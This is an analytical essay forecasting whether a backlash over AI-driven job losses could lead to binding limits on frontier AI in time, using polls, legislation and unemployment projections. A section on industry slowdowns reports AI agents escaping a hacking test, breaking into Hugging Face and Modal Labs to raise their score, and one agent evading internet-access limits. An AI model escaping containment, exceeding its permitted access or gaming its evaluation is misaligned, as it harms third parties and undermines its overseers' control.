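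A middle estimate is about two years, because the government in office will probably resist and voters will have to replace some of its members. If job losses become visible at a random point between federal elections, the average wait for the next election is 12 months. The winners take office about two months later, and passing a law and putting it into effect could reasonably take another ten. If the law has to wait for a new president, the lag could easily exceed three years, as it did in the Depression. The two-year estimate also assumes that the new government acts on AI itself, not just on unemployment.

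A long lag would be ten years or more, and there might never be a binding limit. Job losses from Chinese imports are the main precedent for the delay, and job losses from robots are the main precedent for voters punishing somebody else. A long lag is the most likely outcome if employers keep hiring fewer young people without many layoffs, economists keep disagreeing about the cause, and governments give displaced workers enough help to keep them from demanding more. Employment data through December 2026 fit this pattern better than either of the others, so a lag of two years or less would require job losses to become much larger or much more sudden than they have been.

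## Checking the estimate against AI politics so far

Pressure to slow AI grew quickly in 2026 while unemployment stayed near 4 percent, so large job losses can't have caused it. Voters turned against data centers, AI developers paused some of their own training, and members of Congress proposed banning the most advanced systems. Fear of future job losses probably contributed, but most of the people who called for a slowdown gave other reasons.

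### What voters worry about

About three-quarters of American adults fear AI will cause job losses, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), which averages surveys by Pew, Gallup and other pollsters. People have often ranked jobs above unsafe products and national security among their concerns about AI. Cameron cites an October survey by TIAA, which manages retirement savings, in which 40 percent of people considered AI at work a threat to their retirement plans.

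But hardly anyone names AI when a pollster asks an open question about the country's problems. When Fox News asked one in April 2026, all the answers outside its usual categories came to 1 percent, so at most 1 percent can have named AI, as Hall points out in Free Systems. AI was also missing from the Gallup list of voters' most important issues that McGuire consulted. These results are compatible with the Brookings average, since a person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still care more about the price of food.

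The more recent AP Voter Poll surveyed roughly 100,000 people who voted in the November midterms. About six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society, and about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026). Voters could call several things crucial, so this doesn't mean concern rose from 1 to 25 percent in seven months. About half said the same of high prices, and a slim majority said it of government corruption. When asked for the single top issue, most voters chose the economy or the state of democracy, as Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports. The poll also doesn't show why a quarter of voters called AI crucial; some could have had higher electricity bills in mind, and others a son who can't find work.

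An early reaction to job losses would most likely appear among voters under 30, because the entry-level employment gap affects people in their early twenties. About seven in ten of them voted for Democrats in House races, while in 2024 the youngest voters split roughly evenly between Trump and Harris. Voters under 30 cast only about a tenth of the votes, so a 20-point shift among them moves the national vote by about two points. However, most of them said they were voting to express opposition to Trump, and nothing in the published results connects their shift to AI.

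Hall thinks an economy that grows while jobs disappear would produce a backlash, and people seem to expect that kind of economy. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Their overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100.

In September, 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Majorities in both parties favor regulation when asked in general terms, but Hall reports that Republican support is much lower when the questions are about specific economic measures. A poll that shows broad agreement about AI and jobs may therefore be a poor guide to how many votes a particular bill would get.

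### The data-center revolt

Local votes on data centers come closest to a backlash in the sense used here, because voters made a concrete demand. Cameron reports that J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 2026, 40 of which went against development. Some candidates who had supported the projects also struggled. The count probably exaggerates national opposition, since measures usually get onto a local ballot because someone nearby has organized a campaign. But losing 40 of 41 votes is a bad result for the industry, even in places its opponents chose.

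Most of the complaints concerned electricity and water, and Cameron describes data centers as a proxy for wider anger about the cost of living. An AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that concern about AI's effect on the environment had also risen over the previous year. Matthew Yglesias, whom Hall cites, sees the opposition largely as NIMBYism ("not in my back yard"), residents' resistance to many kinds of construction near their homes. If he is right, many of the same people would have voted against other kinds of building, such as a warehouse.

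Analysts disagree about how much job fears contributed. Cameron writes that they fueled opposition to AI "in part" but doesn't estimate how much. A Wall Street Journal article quoted in The Week's *Who's afraid of AI?* treats energy prices, job losses and harm to children as separate grievances held by different people. A voter who cared only about local employment would have had a reason to support a data center, because building one creates construction jobs. But someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs everywhere might vote against the nearest data center because it is the only part of the industry on the ballot, and the vote totals don't show which of these motives voters had.

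It is also unclear whether the revolt will slow AI. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote that the buildout "was on the ballot this year, and it lost", and expects longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays. She adds that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or made little progress. A company that one county rejects can apply in another. Local refusals would limit frontier model training only if they became so common that developers ran out of sites with enough power.

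A national moratorium would have a much larger effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for one that would last until Congress passes strong AI regulations, but it has not become law.

If opposition to AI succeeded early, it could also postpone the job losses that were supposed to cause a larger backlash. In an analysis for the Peterson Institute that Cameron cites, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek describe a future in which regulation and public skepticism hold back the use of AI and keep its effects on employment manageable. There might then never be enough displaced workers to demand a limit on frontier AI.

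### Why people in the industry want to slow down

In July 2026, some AI agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and reached the internet. They broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face (which hosts AI models and data) and Modal Labs (which rents out computing power). The agents were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

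Sam Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later suggested that developers might have to slow down so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". In August, OpenAI said it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced a wider pause in September, which the Press Trust of India linked to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, and the Associated Press linked to agents that had probed US government websites. None of these pauses lasted long enough to keep new products off the market. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had released the models Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November.

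The same month as the break-in, 1,171 employees of the leading developers made a more general request. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They argued that developers may be close to automating that research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the employees wanted governments to prepare a way to slow down together. The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they did not ask for a pause.

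Dario Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two things had convinced him that developers must slow down. AI had begun to contribute substantially to building its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He thought that a similar but more skilled group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models can teach them more, so an extra year or two would be useful.

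On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators who work inside each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a limit on the overall pace of frontier AI. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next frontier model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Smaller research projects will continue. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and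 a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is using the time to strengthen its safeguards and has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argued that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability (quoted in Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*).

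The table shows whether employment was among the reasons.

| Call or action in 2026 | Employment among the reasons |
|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Not mentioned in the statement |
| OpenAI's pauses, July to September | No; the reported causes are security incidents |
| Amodei's first essay, September | "Serious economic disruption" is on his list of AI's risks, but isn't one of his two reasons for slowing down |
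| White House accord, September | Not part of the reported terms |
| Amodei's second essay, November | Not among the five principles; the risks he stresses are misuse and loss of control |
| OpenAI's statement, November | Not in the passages that Phillips quotes |

Amodei leaves unemployment out of his case for slowing down AI, even though he has warned about it more loudly than almost any other executive. Embarrassment about the jobs Anthropic's customers are eliminating therefore can't explain the omission, though it might lead another company to talk about runaway AI instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have published plans for dealing with job losses, and most of the measures concern money and working hours. Hall reports that OpenAI suggested a 32-hour week without a pay cut, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Anthropic suggested helping displaced workers through a program modeled on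 the one for people who lose jobs to trade. It also raised the possibility of taxing computing power, which would make training somewhat more expensive, but the tax is part of a plan for sharing the gains from AI.

Events earlier in the year also suggest that security incidents influence developers more than layoffs do. In May, Meta laid off 8,000 people, citing a shift toward AI, according to Brookings. No leading developer slowed its training in response. Two months later, OpenAI stopped training after a break-in that hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI's own agents had carried out the break-in, while other companies made most of the layoffs. It still shows that developers have a direct reason to slow down when they lose control of a model but not when a customer lays off staff, so any pressure to slow frontier AI because of job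 losses will have to come from government.

### What Congress and the White House have done

Members of Congress became alarmed in September, after people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Within days, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

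The vote was unlikely to come soon. Trump opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as far from agreement. On September 16, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterms was nearly gone. A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

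Democrats then won both houses and will take over in January 2027. Their plans for AI mention jobs. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised a comprehensive law on the risks to "national security, workers, and consumers", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. But the more specific proposals concern security and oversight. Senator John Hickenlooper wants independent evaluations of AI models, protection against national security threats and clear rules for holding companies accountable. Three House Democrats have formed a group to work on security risks. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee before the election, hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk. Job losses are likely to divide the parties more, if Hall is right about what happens when the questions become specific.

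Sanders has done the most to connect jobs with a slowdown. In a Senate speech on December 2, he called AI a national emergency and discussed threats to jobs, health and humanity's future (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). His bill would make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Companies that violated the law could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January. But his posts about the speech, which Phillips reproduces, give most prominence to the possibility of AI wiping out humanity.

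Sanders also claimed that voters across the country had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI. If he is right, job fears may have influenced politicians who never mention them, because a senator who thinks voters dislike AI for any reason risks less by regulating it. The AP poll gives this some support, since most voters expected AI to do more harm than good.

The White House has shown little interest in a binding limit on AI development. Mowshowitz reports that by late November the United States had a national policy on screening orders for synthetic genetic material. That policy may make biological weapons harder to build, but it doesn't restrict AI development.

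These events offer a rough check on the policy lag, although they began with a security scare rather than job losses. OpenAI disclosed the break-ins on July 21, 2026. Four and a half months later, developers had made voluntary changes, but Congress had passed no limit on frontier AI, even though an election had given the opposition both houses. Trump can veto any limit the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If he blocks a limit and Congress can't override him, the earliest one could become law is January 2029, when the next president takes office. That would be a lag of two and a half years, somewhat longer than the middle estimate of two years for job losses. If Cruz and the Democrats agree on a bill that Trump accepts, the lag could be about a year.

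### What job fears have produced

Fear of job losses has led to many bills, most of which concern how employers use AI. McGuire counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Hall used coding agents to collect state bills from the past three years and found that they concentrate on immediate problems, especially child safety and schools. Most of the bills about work would restrict employee surveillance or the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. A 2026 California measure, for example, targets employers who let AI alone decide to fire someone. Such rules protect workers from unfair treatment by a machine, but they don't stop a manager from cutting ten jobs because software has made them unnecessary.

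Republican state legislators have mostly preferred to collect data, encourage reports on jobs and plan for changes in the workforce. In Congress, Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner similarly proposed in November 2025 that large employers report to the Labor Department on layoffs caused by AI. Such reports could eventually provide the measurements for Hall's automatic trigger, but like Challenger's count, they would still depend on employers to say when AI was the cause.

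In May 2026, Hall reported finding no state or federal bill that responded to mass displacement with the kind of drastic measures he expects from a backlash. At the end of June, Brookings described a "flurry" of proposals prompted by election-year competition, including more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on AI use and public wealth funds. Both accounts can be true because candidates can propose policies long before anybody drafts a bill. Brookings also discusses "brakes", rules that would slow the automation of jobs, such as requirements to keep a person involved in a task. It defines them as measures that don't restrict the wider adoption of AI, so a state could apply all of them without delaying the next frontier model.

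These results are modest partly because the workers most exposed to AI have little organized representation. Just under 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union, and earlier Brookings research found that workers in jobs more exposed to AI are less likely to be members. Most customer service agents and junior programmers have no union to lobby for them, whereas factory workers threatened by imports often had one that could lobby for tariffs.

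Existing unions have started to work with people who want to slow AI for other reasons. The AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping people in charge of AI. So did Pause AI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign about catastrophic risk. Leicht expected this kind of alliance, and it formed before the July break-ins. But an endorsement requires very little of a union, and its members might lose interest in a general slowdown if Congress offered them job protection instead.

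### Whether expected losses can replace actual ones

Expected job losses have not yet led people to demand a slowdown. If they did, the policy lag could begin before any large displacement. Three-quarters of adults already fear job losses, but the legislation these fears have inspired would mostly regulate employers. Similarly, in the experiments, warnings about automation made people more worried without making them much more willing to act.

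Predictions about AI can still influence politics. The September warnings about human extinction alarmed Congress within days. They came from people who worked on the technology, and followed a break-in in which AI agents attacked real companies without permission. Predictions of mass unemployment also come from insiders, but anyone can compare them with an unemployment rate of about 4 percent and with Altman's admission that he had expected more losses by now. An obvious case of displacement, such as a well-known company replacing most of its office staff within a few months, might make the job predictions equally hard to ignore, though it would probably have to be larger than the layoffs at Meta.

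McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 election, but he too thinks voters will first have to experience disruptions themselves. Until they do, fear of job losses seems less likely to start a push for a slowdown than to add supporters to one motivated by other concerns. For example, a senator from a state with many call centers could vote for limits on frontier AI after another security incident and tell voters she was protecting their jobs. Sanders will be well placed to make that argument in 2027, since he will probably chair the Senate committee responsible for labor.

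## Combining the dates into a judgement

A backlash over jobs can still come before AI research is fully automated, but only if AI starts eliminating jobs much faster than it does now. CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026) reported in May that, by Goldman Sachs' estimate, AI had reduced payroll growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The calculations here start from that estimate and project when AI's total effect on the unemployment rate would reach two percentage points, the level at which Hall, in Free Systems, guesses a real backlash would begin. They illustrate how the dates fit together, and most of the inputs are assumptions.

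### From a tenth of a point to two points

Suppose that each year AI adds *g* times as much unemployment as it did the year before. After *n* years the total reaches two points when

0.1 × (*g*^*n* − 1)/(*g* − 1) = 2.

The count starts in spring 2025 because Goldman's 0.1 points cover the year to spring 2026. If the additions double every year, 2^*n* has to equal 21, so *n* is about 4.4 and the date is autumn 2029. If they stay constant, the formula doesn't apply, and reaching the same total takes 20 years at 0.1 points a year.

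| Yearly additions | Total by spring 2027 | Total by spring 2028 | Two points reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.2 | 0.3 | Spring 2045 |
| Doubling | 0.3 | 0.7 | Autumn 2029 |
| Tripling | 0.4 | 1.3 | Autumn 2028 |
| Growing tenfold | 1.1 | 11.1 | Mid-2027 |

The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. Goldman gets its 16,000 by subtracting the 9,000 jobs a month that AI creates by helping workers from the 25,000 it eliminates by replacing them, according to IBTimes UK. Counting only the 25,000 raises the starting figure to almost 0.2 points, which brings the date on the doubling path forward by less than a year, to around the end of 2028. Halving the starting figure delays the date by one year, while halving Hall's threshold brings it forward by a year, to just before the 2028 presidential election.

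Little in the current data suggests that the additions are doubling. A later Goldman estimate, reported by Barchart, put the loss lower, at about 11,000 jobs a month. The entry-level employment gap in ADP's records widened at an annual rate of about 5.6 percentage points up to July 2025 and about 4.4 points from then until June 2026. Employers have blamed AI for many more layoffs in 2026 than in 2025, but the monthly number has not risen during 2026. It averaged nearly 18,000 from January to May and about 9,000 from June to November.

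Some forecasts imply rapid growth in job losses. CBS News cites a Boston Consulting Group projection that AI could eliminate up to 15 percent of American jobs within five years. If all those workers became and stayed unemployed, the yearly additions would have to multiply by about two and a half each year, and the total would pass two points in early 2029. For forecasts of very large losses to come true, the economy would therefore have to follow a path like the doubling or tripling ones. Better AI products could put it on such a path, but it isn't on one yet.

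A recession could cause the same jump without any improvement in AI. Suppose one begins in January 2028, and a third of the displacement Goldman expects over a decade happens that year. If job searches last nine months, unemployment caused by AI passes two percentage points in September, as it does on the tripling path. If voters take another year to blame AI, the backlash starts in autumn 2029 instead, as it does on the doubling path.

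The start date is invented, and the signs in early December 2026 were mixed. According to AskTraders' *US Jobs Report Preview* (2026), the Institute for Supply Management's index of employment in service industries had slipped from 51.4 to 48.9; a reading below 50 means employment is shrinking. A Citigroup economist quoted in Khaleej Times' *US weekly jobless claims drop to more than 57-year low* (2026) warned that a recent tightening of financial conditions had probably not yet affected the labor market. But employers had 1.09 open jobs for every unemployed person in October, slightly more than in September.

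### When a limit would arrive

The next step is to add the policy lag, estimated at six months (short), two years (middle) or ten years (long). The table compares the resulting dates with four dates for dangerous capabilities. The first is November 2026, by which time two such capabilities had arrived: OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks and, by Anthropic's own determination, AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The other three are a fast, an intermediate and a slow date for the full automation of AI research. Each cell lists the policy lags that are short enough for a limit to take effect in time.

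| Path to two points | Limit takes effect (short, middle, long lag) | Reached in 2026 | Automation at end of 2027 | Automation at end of 2030 | Automation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth | Early 2028, mid-2029, mid-2037 | None | None | Short, middle | All |
| Tripling, or a recession in 2028 | Spring 2029, autumn 2030, autumn 2038 | None | None | Short, middle | All |
| Doubling | Spring 2030, autumn 2031, autumn 2039 | None | None | Short | All |
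| Constant | Autumn 2045, spring 2047, spring 2055 | None | None | None | Short, middle |

Todd thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz's date is even earlier: in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. No path to two points of extra unemployment produces a limit by the end of 2027. Tenfold growth with a six-month lag comes closest, missing by a month or two, but it would also mean 11 points of extra unemployment by spring 2028, which is more than almost anyone predicts.

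The automation date of end-2030 is an assumption, chosen because the late 2020s and early 2030s are the easiest dates to defend. In that column, with tripling and a two-year lag, the limit arrives only about three months before full automation, so a single lawsuit could make it late. With doubling and the same lag, it arrives most of a year too late. If full automation instead came by the end of 2028, which Clark gives a 60 percent chance, a backlash would be in time only with tenfold growth and the short lag.

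The 2050 column is the most favorable to the argument and probably the least accurate. It uses the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical job, and AI research should be automated before then.

Even the cells where a limit arrives in time assume that the backlash produces a limit on AI development, but it may produce other policies instead. Xinhua's *U.S. private sector adds 76,000 jobs in Nov* (2026) reports that Darrell West of Brookings expects the Democrats, who take over Congress in January 2027, to push for new jobs, the rehiring of federal employees and fewer layoffs linked to AI. Congress could do all of that without slowing AI training.

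Weighting the capability dates gives a rough probability. Take someone who thinks there is a 35 percent chance of full automation by the end of 2028, a 35 percent chance that it comes between 2029 and 2032, and a 30 percent chance that it comes later or never. Suppose this person also judges the chance that a jobs backlash limits development in time to be 2 percent in the first case, 15 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. The overall chance is

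0.35 × 0.02 + 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.50 ≈ 0.21.

The weights are guesses, and the 50 percent is generous because a limit might never come. Nearly three-quarters of the 21 percent comes from the third case. With other reasonable weights, too, most of the chance that job losses slow AI in time comes from futures where automation arrives late, which are also the futures where governments have the most time to act for other reasons. Raising the chance of automation by 2028 to 60 percent, and lowering the other two to 25 and 15 percent, would reduce the overall chance to about 12 percent.

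### Errors that change the answer

Forecasting job losses and capabilities separately can easily overstate the chance that a backlash over job losses changes policy before full automation. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, job losses large enough to affect elections come in 2028 and full automation in 2029. If it is slow, the same events come in 2034 and 2035. If policy takes two years to respond, it comes too late in both cases, so the chance of success is zero. Someone who treats the dates as independent would also count job losses in 2028 followed by automation in 2035, and conclude that the chance is 25 percent.

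That combination requires AI that can replace many office workers in 2028 but can't take over research for another seven years. It could happen, because a recession could bring job losses forward without any progress in AI, and so could employers reorganizing around the models they already have. Epoch AI's argument that companies will automate ordinary work first also supports this possibility. The right answer in this example is therefore between zero and 25 percent. The opposite combination, early automation of research and late job losses, is easier to explain, because developers can use a model in their own research long before other employers have adapted to it.

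Treating fear of job losses as actual job losses dates the start of the policy lag too early. Fortune (2026) reported in June that 65 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to a University of Pennsylvania survey. It also quoted Brookings researchers who attributed a spreading "techlash" to workers' fears for their jobs. A two-year policy lag starting with that survey would end in May 2028, more than two years before a limit would arrive on the tripling path. But fears about jobs have so far led mostly to bills about how employers use AI.

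Announced layoffs can mislead in a similar way. Goldman counts 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies linked to AI, while Challenger had counted 193,226 job cuts by the end of October. Infobae warns against adding the two, because they overlap by an unknown amount. Neither figure measures how many people are out of work.

It is also a mistake to use one date for every risk. A jobs backlash may seem pointless to someone who thinks only of cyberattacks, because AI has already reached OpenAI's Critical level. Someone who thinks only of AI that can do every professional's job may conclude that decades remain. A limit in 2029 would be too late to prevent Astra's hacking skills but might still be in time to prevent fully automated research. Nobody has a firm enough date for AI that helps design new biological weapons to include it in the table.

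#### Displaced workers find other jobs

The formula for unemployment also errs by assuming that everyone AI puts out of work stays unemployed, when most displaced workers find another job. NDTV Profit's *15 Million Jobs At Risk From AI?* cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on workers who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 after holding them for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were employed again, as were 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. But Goldman found that people who lost jobs in AI-exposed occupations took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find new work and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later.

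If 30 percent of the people unemployed because of AI are still unemployed a year later, and 30 percent of those a year after that, the total after *n* years becomes

0.1 × (*g*^*n* − 0.3^*n*)/(*g* − 0.3).

The two-point date moves from autumn 2029 to mid-2030 on the doubling path, but by only about three months on the tripling path, because most of the unemployed on that path lost their jobs recently. The constant path changes most, because its total never rises above 0.14 points. Displacement at today's rate would therefore never reach Hall's threshold, and the 2040s limits in the bottom row of the table would no longer apply.

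Unemployment is also an incomplete measure of anger. Workers displaced by past automation often lost more earnings than other people who had lost jobs, according to a Goldman study described in IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). A former claims clerk who now earns less in a shop may vote as an unemployed person would, but she doesn't count toward the two points.

### How restrictions move both dates

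The dates also depend on what developers and governments do. Withholding a strong model delays job losses as well as misuse. Anthropic is withholding new frontier models from general release until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical repost that quotes Amodei. The company can still use new models in its own research after a 14-day wait.

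If every leading developer held back its models for six months but used them internally, this could delay job losses by up to six months without delaying full automation. On the tripling path with a two-year lag, the limit would move from autumn 2030 to spring 2031, past the assumed automation date. If only one company held back, the effect would be smaller because employers could buy from its competitors. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

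A rule about internal use has the opposite effect. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one, and to let an agency extend the wait. If full automation is four model generations away, a 90-day wait for each would delay it by up to a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by up to eight weeks. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. Developers could still sell the new model in the meantime, so the rule would not necessarily delay job losses.

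Limits on internal use therefore make a backlash more likely to come in time, while limits on sales make it less likely. The political benefit is still a poor reason to sell a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, because misuse could begin immediately and the benefit might never come.

A slowdown adopted for other reasons would also give a jobs backlash more time. Suppose that fear of cyberattacks leads to a law in 2027 that postpones full automation from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032. Employers would keep adopting the AI they could already buy. On the doubling path with a two-year lag, a response to job losses would take effect in autumn 2031, which would now be early enough. The response would also be easier to achieve, because Congress could tighten an existing law. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes a broad federal override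 of state laws, so under Amodei's plan a state with heavy job losses might be able to add its own limits.

Two things could spoil this. If the law slowed the models that employers buy as much as the ones that developers use, displacement would come later too, and the backlash would gain little. The slowdown could also cost jobs. Barchart reports that data-center construction has added 212,000 jobs since 2022, about 0.12 percent of the labor force and slightly more than the unemployment that Goldman attributes to AI in its starting year. If a limit on training stopped that construction, electricians who lost their jobs would have a clear reason to blame Congress.

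### Readings that should change the judgement

The unemployment rate will be slow to show which path the economy is on, and other figures should move sooner. A rate still near 4 percent in May 2027 would make the tenfold path very hard to believe. But the doubling path would have added only 0.2 points since spring 2026, and the tripling path 0.3, which is too little to notice.

| Indicator | Publisher | Frequency | Reading that would matter |
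|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP Research | Monthly | Employment in the most exposed jobs falls across all ages, or a gap opens among workers over 35 |
| Unemployment and participation | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | Unemployment above 5 percent, or participation well below 61.9 percent, while the economy grows |
| Job openings and hiring | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | Hiring falls further in office industries while their sales grow |
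| Unemployment claims | Labor Department | Weekly | Continuing claims climb for months while new claims stay low |
| Job cuts citing AI | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Monthly | More than 40,000 a month for several months, mostly outside technology |
| Firms using AI | Census Bureau | Every two weeks | The share rises by a percentage point a month, twice the recent pace |
| Research speedup and time horizons | METR | Irregular | Models do well on tests of judgement, or make major contributions to training without people |
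| Threshold decisions | OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Irregular | A developer says an existing model can replace its research staff |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a dashboard that extends the Stanford payroll study with monthly updates, is probably the best early warning of AI job losses. It shows that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown by 1.1 percent a year across all ages since November 2022, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year. These occupations account for 38.3 percent of jobs in the sample, so if their employment went from growing by 1 percent a year to shrinking by 4 percent, the sample would have about 2 percent fewer jobs after a year than on the current trend. The lab already sees faint signs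 of the same pattern among workers as old as 34, and a clear decline there would suggest that displacement was spreading beyond beginners.

Unemployment by occupation is a useful check. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment is rising in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than in the least exposed. If it started rising faster in the most exposed occupations, it would be harder to blame a general shortage of openings.

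The number of people who keep claiming unemployment benefits after their first week may show a hiring freeze before layoffs rise. It was 1.73 million in late November, according to Khaleej Times. A long rise in this number while new claims stayed low would mean that people who had lost jobs couldn't find new ones.

Challenger's figures need the most caution. At November's pace, the announced job cuts that employers attribute to AI would take more than 13 years to reach 3.4 million, the number of people represented by Hall's two percentage points. The firm's encouraging count of hiring plans isn't a much better guide, since about 72 percent of the planned hires in 2026 were for seasonal jobs, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German market report.

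Judging whether a backlash will come in time requires both the job figures and the capability figures. If displacement spread to experienced workers while AI still did badly on METR's tests of judgement, a timely backlash would be much more likely. If displacement and test scores jumped together, the chance would improve less than people might think from headlines about layoffs, because Congress would have no more time than before between visible job losses and dangerous capabilities. Strong results on judgement with stable employment would be the worst combination for anyone relying on job losses to slow AI.

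Bad news about capabilities may also reach the public late. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remain very uncertain about it. Several months without an announcement from a developer would therefore be only weak evidence that automated research was far away.
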